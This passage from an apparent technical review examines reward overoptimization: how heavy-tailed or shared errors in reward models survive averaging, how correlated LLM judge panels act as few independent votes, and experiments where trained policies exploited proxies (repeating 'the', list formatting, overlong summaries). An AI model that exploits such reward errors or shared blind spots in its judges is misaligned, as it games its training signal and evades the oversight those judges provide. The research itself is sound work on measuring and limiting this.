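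El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a variant that needs fewer resources, in which the optimizer doesn't know which of the J measures will score it. They expect this to work much like averaging if the optimizer maximizes its expected score. That expected score is the average of the J scores, so this variant has the same tail as the ensemble. They leave open whether random scoring can be made robust when some of the measures are heavy-tailed.

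### Errors without a finite mean

When the tail exponent a is at most 1, the error has no finite mean, and averaging does harm even at moderate thresholds. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove that if independent errors each exceed x with probability x^(−a) for every x ≥ 1, the average of two or more of them is more likely than a single error to exceed any threshold above 1.

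For two errors with a = 1, the average reaches x if either error reaches 2x − 1, since the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one does is (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)², which is already larger than 1/x, the chance for a single error. At x = 5, a single error exceeds the threshold 20% of the time, and the average of two exceeds it 24% of the time. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) emphasizes that the result holds for any weights, so giving some members more weight than others doesn't avoid the problem.

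Chen and colleagues describe two competing effects of pooling insurance losses. Each person suffers a loss more often, because anyone's loss affects everybody, but each loss is smaller. When losses have an infinite mean, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size. The theorem also covers losses that occur only after a rare triggering event, which more closely resembles a reward model that is accurate on most outputs and badly wrong on a few.

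The Lévy distribution, which Kwa and colleagues tried in their simulation, is an extreme case with a = 1/2. The average of ten independent Lévy errors has the same distribution as ten times a single error.

If the errors have a finite mean, their average has the same mean as a single error, so it can't be more likely than a single error to exceed every threshold. For power laws with exponent a above 1, *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) shows that averaging reduces the spread. Since a real reward model's scores have a maximum, its errors always have a finite mean, and an exponent below 1 could at most describe them over a limited range. The more realistic worry is an exponent slightly above 1, where averaging helps only a little.

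### When the delay is long enough

Some heavy tails respond to averaging much better than power laws do. For Weibull errors with tail e^(−x^k) and k below 1, which physicists call stretched exponentials, the rule gives

P(average error > t) ≈ J × e^(−(Jt)^k).

The factor J now appears inside the exponent, so the multiplier on the number of outputs a search needs grows with the size of the error instead of staying fixed. For k = 0.5, a single reward model makes an error above 100 about once in 22,000 outputs. The average of ten reward models has an error that large about once in 4 trillion outputs, so finding one takes roughly 200 million times as many outputs.

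When true value is also heavy-tailed, averaging can change whether selection gains any true value in the limit. In the earlier case, where the error has the tail e^(−√x) and true value has half its scale, selection with one reward model gains nothing in the limit. The average of three errors has a tail of about 3e^(−√(3t)), which is lighter than true value's e^(−√(2t)), so nearly all of a very high score is then true value. Averaging can't cause this change when the tails are power laws.

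*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for this kind of tail, the score that best-of-N can reach is bounded by a quantity of order (ln N)^(1/k). It concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, in contrast to training with a KL penalty. The bound limits how far selection can inflate the score, but it doesn't guarantee that true value keeps rising. For an independent error with k below 1 and a bounded V, the gain in V still goes to zero as N grows.

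Even with power-law errors, averaging may delay the damage long enough for developers' needs. Gui and colleagues prove that changes within the top fraction δ of scores can shift the expected true value of the best-of-N winner by at most Nδ times the range of V. Suppose averaging confines the damage from large errors to the top 1 in 100,000 scores. At N = 256, the most answers per problem in their tests on real models, the damage is then at most 0.26% of the range. At N = 60,000, the largest value in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the bound is 60%, too high to offer real protection.

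El-Mhamdi and Hoang's objection therefore matters most when the tail exponent is small and the search is very large. With a = 3 and a few hundred draws, averaging ten reward models with independent errors would remove most of the problem. But independence is a strong assumption. As Afrin and Shihab stress, averaging does not remove heavy-tailed errors that the models share.

### One heavy-tailed member

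The members of an ensemble can have different kinds of error. Foss and colleagues prove that if one error is subexponential and another has a much lighter tail, their sum has the same tail as the subexponential one alone. One heavy-tailed reward model therefore determines the far tail of the average, even if the other models' errors have much lighter tails. If several members have power-law errors, the one with the smallest exponent a dominates the far tail.

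When one of J members has a power-law error and the rest have light-tailed errors, only that member can produce a large error. The others can't cancel its largest errors, so averaging only divides them by J. Large errors are then J^a times rarer in the average than in that member. For ten models and a = 3, the factor is 1,000, compared with 100 when all ten are heavy-tailed.

Suppose nine reward models in the good-or-bad example have standard normal errors and the tenth has the power-law error with a = 3. The share of good outputs above a threshold t is 0.97 at t = 2, 0.79 at t = 3 and 0.66 at t = 5, and it keeps falling toward 0.50 as t rises. Without the tenth model, the share would exceed 0.999 at t = 2 and approach 1. The damage is confined to strong selection, since only about one output in 11,000 passes t = 3. A developer who selects that strictly would gain more by removing the tenth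 model than by adding many others.

Weighting the members by the inverse of their error variance, which works well for normal errors, would roughly double the chance of a large averaged error here. The tenth model's power-law error has a variance of only 0.75, against 1 for the normal errors, so that model would get the largest weight, 0.13 instead of 0.10. Variance is a poor guide to the tail, because a model that is slightly more accurate on ordinary outputs can be far worse on extreme ones.

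The same arithmetic is a reason to test each reward model separately. A large error of a given size is 1,000 times more common in the tenth model's own scores than in the average, so a sample too small to reveal the problem in the average could easily reveal it in the tenth model.

### Medians and minimums

Other ways of combining scores do change the exponent. The median of five scores can be far too high only if at least three models greatly overrate the same output, and the minimum only if all five do. For independent power-law errors with exponent a, the median of five has exponent 3a and the minimum 5a, while the average keeps exponent a. With a = 3, an error above 10 occurs about once in 17,000 outputs for the average of five, once in 100 million for the median and once in 10¹⁵ for the minimum. These tails are still power laws, so with a bounded V the gain would eventually disappear,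 but only at values of N that no developer could reach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose using robust statistics, which can produce light-tailed estimates from heavy-tailed data. Wierman describes one such method, the median of means, which divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Its guarantee applies to a failure probability chosen in advance, and a smaller probability requires more groups. An ensemble of five or ten reward models is too small for the guarantee to cover the very rare errors that matter under strong selection.

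## Why errors shared by all the proxies survive averaging

Taking the median or minimum of an ensemble's scores protects only against errors that its members make separately. An error that all of them share affects the median and the minimum as much as the mean, so an ensemble helps less when more of its members' error is shared.

### What correlation costs

Write the error of reward model j as X_j = c + Y_j. The shared error c is the same for every member on a given output, and the individual error Y_j belongs to that member alone. Let these parts be independent of one another, and let every member have the same error variance, Var(X). Averaging J members leaves c as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by J. If r is the correlation between two members' errors, c accounts for a fraction r of Var(X), and the averaged error has variance

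Var(X) × (r + (1 − r)/J) = Var(X) × (1/J + (J − 1)r/J).

Afrin and Shihab show that the formula also holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, with r as the average over all pairs. Independent errors would give Var(X)/J, so J correlated models reduce the variance only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones. This effective number, which comes from survey statistics, can't exceed 1/r when r is positive.

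| Correlation r | 4 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

When the errors of any two reward models have correlation r = 0.5, averaging four models reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than 2 independent ones. In the best-of-100 example, where value and error are both normal with variance 1, the output selected using one reward model is worth 1.77 on average. Averaging four independent models raises that to 2.24. With r = 0.5, four models raise it to 1.97, and infinitely many would raise it only to 2.05.

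Accuracy levels off in the same way. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a combination of equally good models whose errors are equally correlated. By that formula, if each model is right 84% of the time, a combination of four is right 98% of the time when their errors are independent. If the correlation between errors is r = 0.5, the combination is right 90% of the time, and adding more models can't raise its accuracy above 92%.

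A heavy-tailed shared error is worse because averaging J models divides one model's large individual error by J but leaves the shared error unchanged. Suppose the shared error c and each individual error Y_j have the power-law tail x^(−3). A single reward model's error then exceeds a large x with probability of about 2x^(−3). In the average of ten models, the individual errors contribute only x^(−3)/100 to this probability, but c still contributes x^(−3). Averaging ten models therefore only about halves the probability of a large error, whereas it would reduce it by a factor of 100 if their errors were fully independent. Adding more models reduces the probability almost no further.

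### Disagreement measures the part that cancels

Developers might hope to notice shared errors by comparing the members' scores. A natural measure of disagreement is the average squared distance between each member's score and the ensemble mean. But every score contains V + c, and so does the mean, so both terms drop out of the difference. Afrin and Shihab derive its expected value as

((J − 1)/J) × Var(Y),

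where Var(Y) is the variance of the individual errors. (If some members are more generous than others on a particular prompt, that adds to the disagreement too, although it doesn't affect which output wins.)

Suppose one ensemble of four proxies has a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.04, while another has no shared error and individual errors with variance 4. Expected disagreement is 0.03 in the first ensemble and 3 in the second, yet their averages are almost equally accurate, with error variances of 1.01 and 1.00. A rule that penalizes disagreement, such as the uncertainty-weighted score of Coste and colleagues, can't penalize the shared error.

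Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can identify the shared error, because adding any quantity h to an output's true value and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. If all the reward models give long answers 10 extra points, either long answers are 10 points better or the models share a 10-point bias, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

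Researchers often estimate each member's error by subtracting the score of a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true value, but this can mislead too. If the stand-in has an independent error of its own, that error enters every difference and is indistinguishable from an error the members share. Suppose four members have independent errors with variance 1, and the stand-in's error also has variance 1. The measured correlation is then 0.5, and the four members appear to count as only 1.6 independent ones. If the stand-in instead has the same bias as the members, the subtraction cancels that bias, and researchers underestimate the shared error.

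Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each member's error against two stand-ins whose own errors are unrelated to each other and to the members'. Taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements makes the stand-ins' errors average out. They consider this most credible when the two stand-ins work differently, for instance an exact answer checker and a held-out reward model. In their comparison, two held-out stand-ins from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

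### Why a low correlation is weak protection

Even a correctly measured correlation can miss the errors that matter under strong selection. Let V be standard normal, and let each member's individual error be normal with variance 1. The shared error c is 10 for one output in a thousand and zero for the rest. Its variance is about 0.1, so the correlation between two members' errors is 0.09. By the formula, ten members count as 5.5 independent ones and a very large ensemble counts as 11, which looks reassuring.

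Best-of-1000 nevertheless samples at least one of the overrated outputs 63% of the time. When it does, it almost always selects one, because the best ordinary output scores less than 5 and an overrated one scores about 10. Adding members to the ensemble does not change this. The table gives the expected true value of the selected output.

| Draws N | Chance of meeting an overrated output | One reward model | Very large ensemble | Error-free score |
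|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.61 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.97 | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.06 | 1.50 | 3.85 |

The ensemble is better than the single model in every row, but both lose true value between N = 100 and N = 1,000. After that, true value recovers slowly, since selection still favors the best of the overrated outputs. The ensemble would need about a million draws to match the true value that an error-free score would give with a thousand.

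If the shared error were normal with the same variance, the correlation and the effective number would be the same, but best-of-1000 with a very large ensemble would select an output worth 3.09 instead of 1.37.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the corresponding result for right and wrong answers. When every model in a pool is wrong on the same question, no vote or other rule that chooses among their answers can be right. For three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them are wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong models is always even, with every such combination equally common, they are never all wrong. If the number is always odd, again with every such combination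 equally common, they are all wrong on one question in four.

Chen also analyzes a setup much like the worked example, in which every model gets the same small fraction of questions wrong and errors on the rest are independent. As the pool grows, the all-wrong rate can't fall below that fraction. A standard bell-curve model of dependence with the same pairwise correlation predicts that the rate falls to zero.

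To see which description fits better, Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while the bell-curve model predicted 2.1%. Fitting a separate correlation for every pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The discrepancy grew with the number of models, from none for two to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail a problem. Using the ordinary correlation of right-or-wrong outcomes would have exaggerated the discrepancy to a factor of 32, a mistake Chen reports making in an earlier version.

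The question format had a large effect on how often every model was wrong. When Chen posed 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, that rate was indistinguishable from zero. With the options removed, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since some model in a large pool will usually guess right. Reward models mostly score free-form outputs, so low joint failure on multiple-choice tests is weak evidence that reward models rarely fail together.

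Chen recommends measuring joint failure directly on graded questions, though this can take many labels when errors are rare. In the worked example, a developer would have to grade about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one that the whole ensemble overrates. Grading the outputs that best-of-1000 selects takes far fewer labels. Because 63% of them are overrated, grading five gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Either method works only if the grader does not share the ensemble's bias.

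### What reward models trained on the same preferences share

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on shared errors in reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, and these were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models' scores diverged on outputs that one of them had selected.

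With best-of-64, the selecting model scored its winners 2.21 points above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored the gain at 1.96 points, and models from other pretraining runs scored it at 1.68. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore error that models from different runs didn't share, but models from the same run shared about half of that error. This explains why varying only the fine-tuning helps less than varying the pretraining too. The remaining 1.68 points illustrate the identification limit, because they could be real quality, error common to all 25 models, or a mixture.

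To find common errors, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that became much more frequent during reinforcement learning than in the human preference data. They compared policies trained on single reward models with policies trained on the mean of five from different pretraining runs:

- In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
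- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing near that length.
- When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, with every member and with the ensemble.

The lists are the clearest case of error, since the people who compared the answers showed no preference for them. The lists also show that a bias can survive averaging without being equally strong in all the proxies. Short, vague summaries are a less clear case because they may really be more consistent with the source, so part of the problem there is rewarding only consistency.

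During the same training, reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Disagreement can therefore rise even while the policy exploits errors that the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

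Their choice of evaluator also affected the results. They mostly used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When they instead used a general language model not trained on that data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate. The larger reward model had probably failed to detect some of the damage because it had learned some of the same errors as the proxies.

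### Mistakes that models from different companies share

Developers could try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, but a shared error affects an ensemble in the same way whatever its cause.

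Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They took the observed agreement between two models' answer probabilities, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, and divided by the largest value that difference could take. Among 130 models, the more accurate a model was, the more similar it tended to be to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this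 trend. They warn that the trend could undermine panels of language-model judges.

In the same paper, nine language models graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Shared error therefore depends partly on which model writes the outputs. If the policy resembles its judges, they are likely to miss the mistakes it tends to make.

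### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have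 been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors were independent.

Ambiguous items could inflate these figures, because a judge may give a defensible answer that most people rejected. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, so ambiguity accounts for only a little of the shortfall. In a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because their majority defines the correct answers, and it treats them as interchangeable.

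Other panels show similar limits. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of language models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. Together they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of its members.

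*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared smaller open-weight judges with leading commercial ones on pairs of responses. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

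| Panel | Members | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The better judges' errors are more correlated, but these judges don't share more error in absolute terms. The shared variance is the correlation multiplied by the variance of a judge's right-or-wrong errors. Based on figures from Hossain and colleagues, it is about 0.041 for the three commercial judges and 0.045 for the five open-weight models with a single style of prompt. The commercial judges avoid most of the individual error but little of the shared error, so averaging has less left to remove. The effective number measures how much averaging improves on one member,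 so a panel with a low effective number can still be more accurate than a panel with a higher one.

Hossain and colleagues also simulated errors concentrated in part of a panel and found that the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### How little better selection can get

These panels judged fixed sets of answers, whereas Afrin and Shihab tested best-of-N selection on the average score. In one audit, ensembles of four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. Going from one reward model to four reduced the winner's overstatement (its score minus its true value) by about a third with one generating model and almost half with the other. It reduced the loss of true value relative to the best available output by only 10% and 16%. Afrin and Shihab measured true value with a held-out reward model, so some of the apparent shared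 error may be that model's own noise, and the real effective size could be higher than 1.5.

A second audit avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where an exact check of the answer gives its true value. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible ensembles of five reward models and selected among up to 32 answers per problem. Compared with single reward models, all five together raised the share of correct selections by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058) and reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The five-model mean selected a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the other rules, including weights based on the error covariance, did measurably better than the mean.

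The normal model with r = 0.5 shows the same pattern. In best-of-100, moving from one reward model to four reduces the overstatement from 1.77 to 1.23 but raises true value only from 1.77 to 1.97. A smaller overstatement therefore doesn't prove that selection is much better. The mathematics audit is a narrow test, however, because the small model that generated the answers was right only 3% of the time.

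### How far diversity helps

Defenders of ensembles reply that developers can choose members with different errors. The variance formula shows why this would help. With nine judges, reducing the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 3.5, which adding any number of judges at the old correlation could not achieve.

Superficial differences between judges do little to raise the effective number. It rose by only 0.11 when Hossain and colleagues added a judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed. Choosing different model families has had mixed results. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel it was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the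 effective number to 1.9. Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion about families, because their two-model ensembles both came from one family.

Mixing strong and weak judges lowered the correlation much more. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of commercial and open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six commercial ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the commercial judges had a smaller advantage, and the mixed panel was the most accurate tested.

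A less accurate reward model can improve an average as much as a more accurate one if its errors are independent. If a model has an error variance of 1, averaging it with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with its own lowers the variance to 0.75. Averaging it instead with a model that has independent errors and twice the variance gives the same result. If the independent model's error variance is above 3, the average is worse than the original model alone.

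Chen's experiments fit this calculation. Across 455 combinations of three language models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on hard questions, because weaker models could outvote the strong one. Chen then compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers sampled from the best model. The correlation was 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the repeated samples. The different models were more accurate by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, where the different models had a correlation of 0.59, their advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

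A larger change would be to add evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as the output of a program that checks a proof or runs code. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss the value of such evidence, because it may matter only on the few questions where one vote decides the result.

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on answers that nobody had optimized against the panel. When researchers did train a policy against a deliberately varied ensemble, it helped only partly. Eisenstein and colleagues found less overoptimization when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, but the policy still produced the lists and overlong summaries. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy collapsed late in training with an ensemble of judges, as it did with a single judge.

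## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

Most published measurements suggest that reward-model scores are light-tailed. But researchers have found some reward models whose top-scoring outputs are worse than average. In those cases, this is more likely to happen because error depends on quality than because very large errors are too common. The evidence covers few models and tasks, and no test can rule out problems at values of N much larger than those tested.

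### What researchers can measure

Without an independent measure of quality, researchers can observe only the proxy score U, not the error X. If X is independent of the true value V, an output of ordinary quality with an error of t scores about t, so the tail of U is at least about as heavy as the tail of X. Light-tailed scores then imply light-tailed errors, but heavy-tailed scores would be ambiguous because the heavy tail could come from V.

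If V and X are dependent, scores can be light-tailed even when errors are heavy-tailed, for instance when a reward model gives ordinary scores to disastrous outputs. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual. Such errors would also affect selection less, since outputs with ordinary scores are rarely chosen.

Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test. If every answer is either correct (V = 1) or incorrect (V = 0), the scores of the incorrect answers are their errors. Researchers can then study the tail of X itself and check whether the top-scoring answers are correct.

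The Hill estimator is the standard tool for power-law tails. It takes the K largest values, divides each by the (K+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law, the result estimates 1/a. Researchers plot the estimate for many choices of K and look for a flat stretch, which light-tailed data shouldn't produce.

A log-survival plot shows log P(U > x) against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail curves downward, and a heavy tail flattens out. Gui and colleagues recommend making this plot for incorrect answers, because its limiting slope gives the λ that determines whether best-of-N keeps improving, levels off or loses its gain when error is independent of value. They didn't estimate λ on their public data, which had only 32 answers per prompt.

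The Hill estimator can mislead on reward-model scores. For exponential data with rate 1, it gives about 0.18 for the top 1% of values and 0.13 for the top 0.1%. A power law with a = 5 gives 0.20 at both levels, which is hard to tell apart from 0.18 in a small sample. The estimate also depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 5 to every exponential value lowers the top 1% estimate from 0.18 to about 0.10.

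*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses scores between 0 and 1. Because these scores have a fixed maximum, it converts each score U to 1/(1 − U) before applying the Hill estimator. A "heavy tail" in that paper means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few have very large errors.

Tests that use only scores have a more basic problem with best-of-N, which depends on the ranking of the outputs, not the size of their scores. Replacing every score with its logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, but best-of-N still picks the same output. The theorems about tails apply on the scale where a score is the value plus an independent error, and nobody knows whether a reward model's raw scores are on that scale. The size of the scores does matter in reinforcement learning, because training maximizes their average.

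### The first test

Kwa and colleagues ran the first test of this question in 2024, on two open reward models: a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). (The paper's text lists Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but its plots are labeled Starling.) They also used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

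Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on text written by Llama both looked approximately normal. For Starling, the Hill estimate never stabilized, and a comparison with the exponential distribution indicated a lighter tail.

Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues judged this consistent with a light tail, which is reasonable because exponential data can produce a similar estimate. But a power law with a = 5 would also give 0.20, and for Student-t errors with that exponent, the best N in the good-or-bad example was only 22 to 24. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

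Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores directly. They ran 1,000 steps of Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best input they found scored only about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's own text, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Selecting roughly the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs has the same KL divergence, and they say it would raise the score far more.

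The search therefore found no sign of the enormous but reasonably likely scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires. Kwa and colleagues note that the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and that a stronger method might find higher scores.

They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a proxy with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. The proxy was a reward model's score, treated as the true value, plus an artificial error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its outputs consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score exceeded a billion. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find and exploit such an error, but it doesn't show that real reward models have one.

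### Gold scores that rose and then fell

If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimization should keep raising true value in the long run. Gao and colleagues had already observed the opposite in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons it had labeled. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

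Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's average gold score to zero. Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score:

- best-of-N: d × (c₁ − c₂ × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (c₁ − c₂ × ln d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

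In the best-of-N formula, c₁ measures the initial gain and c₂ measures the harm that accumulates as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂), returns to the baseline at four times the peak's KL divergence, and then falls without limit. Larger proxies had a smaller c₂, and training on more comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

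Kwa and colleagues think the difference from their own results most likely comes from dependence between error and value. Their two other possible explanations are that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, and that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

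The growth of the proxy scores is further evidence against heavy tails. Gao and colleagues found that these scores eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line didn't fit them well overall. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, d grows by a factor of 1.3, and so does the expected best of N draws from a normal distribution. If the scores had a power-law tail with a = 3, the best score would have grown almost fourfold. The proxy scores therefore appear to have been light-tailed over the range of the experiment.

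The best-of-N formula is also more consistent with dependent errors than with independent ones. For large enough d, it predicts that selected outputs are worse than random ones, which can't happen if errors are independent. But that prediction is an extrapolation, and even independent light-tailed errors can produce a decline over a limited range.

### Reward models with labeled answers

Gui and colleagues made a broader test in October 2026, using answers that people or programs can mark as correct or incorrect. They first rewrote the result of best-of-N in terms of ranks. Let Q(q) be the average true value of outputs at score quantile q, so that q = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of the base policy's outputs. The winner's expected true value is then

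∫₀¹ Q(q) × N × q^(N − 1) dq.

The factor N × q^(N − 1) puts more weight on the top quantiles as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of the weight is on the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse with more draws only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Researchers can therefore look for the failure without assuming anything about the shape of the error.

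Gui and colleagues used data from a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with about 500 prompts each. Thirteen reward models scored all the answers, which gave 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair, they compared the correctness of the four top-scoring answers with that of all 32.

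In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six pairs were all in programming.

| Reward model | Correct programs ranked above incorrect ones | Best N | Loss of correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
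| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The last four models in the table ranked programs worse than chance, so selecting on their scores did harm from the second draw onward. A developer could find this ordinary ranking failure without examining the extreme tail.

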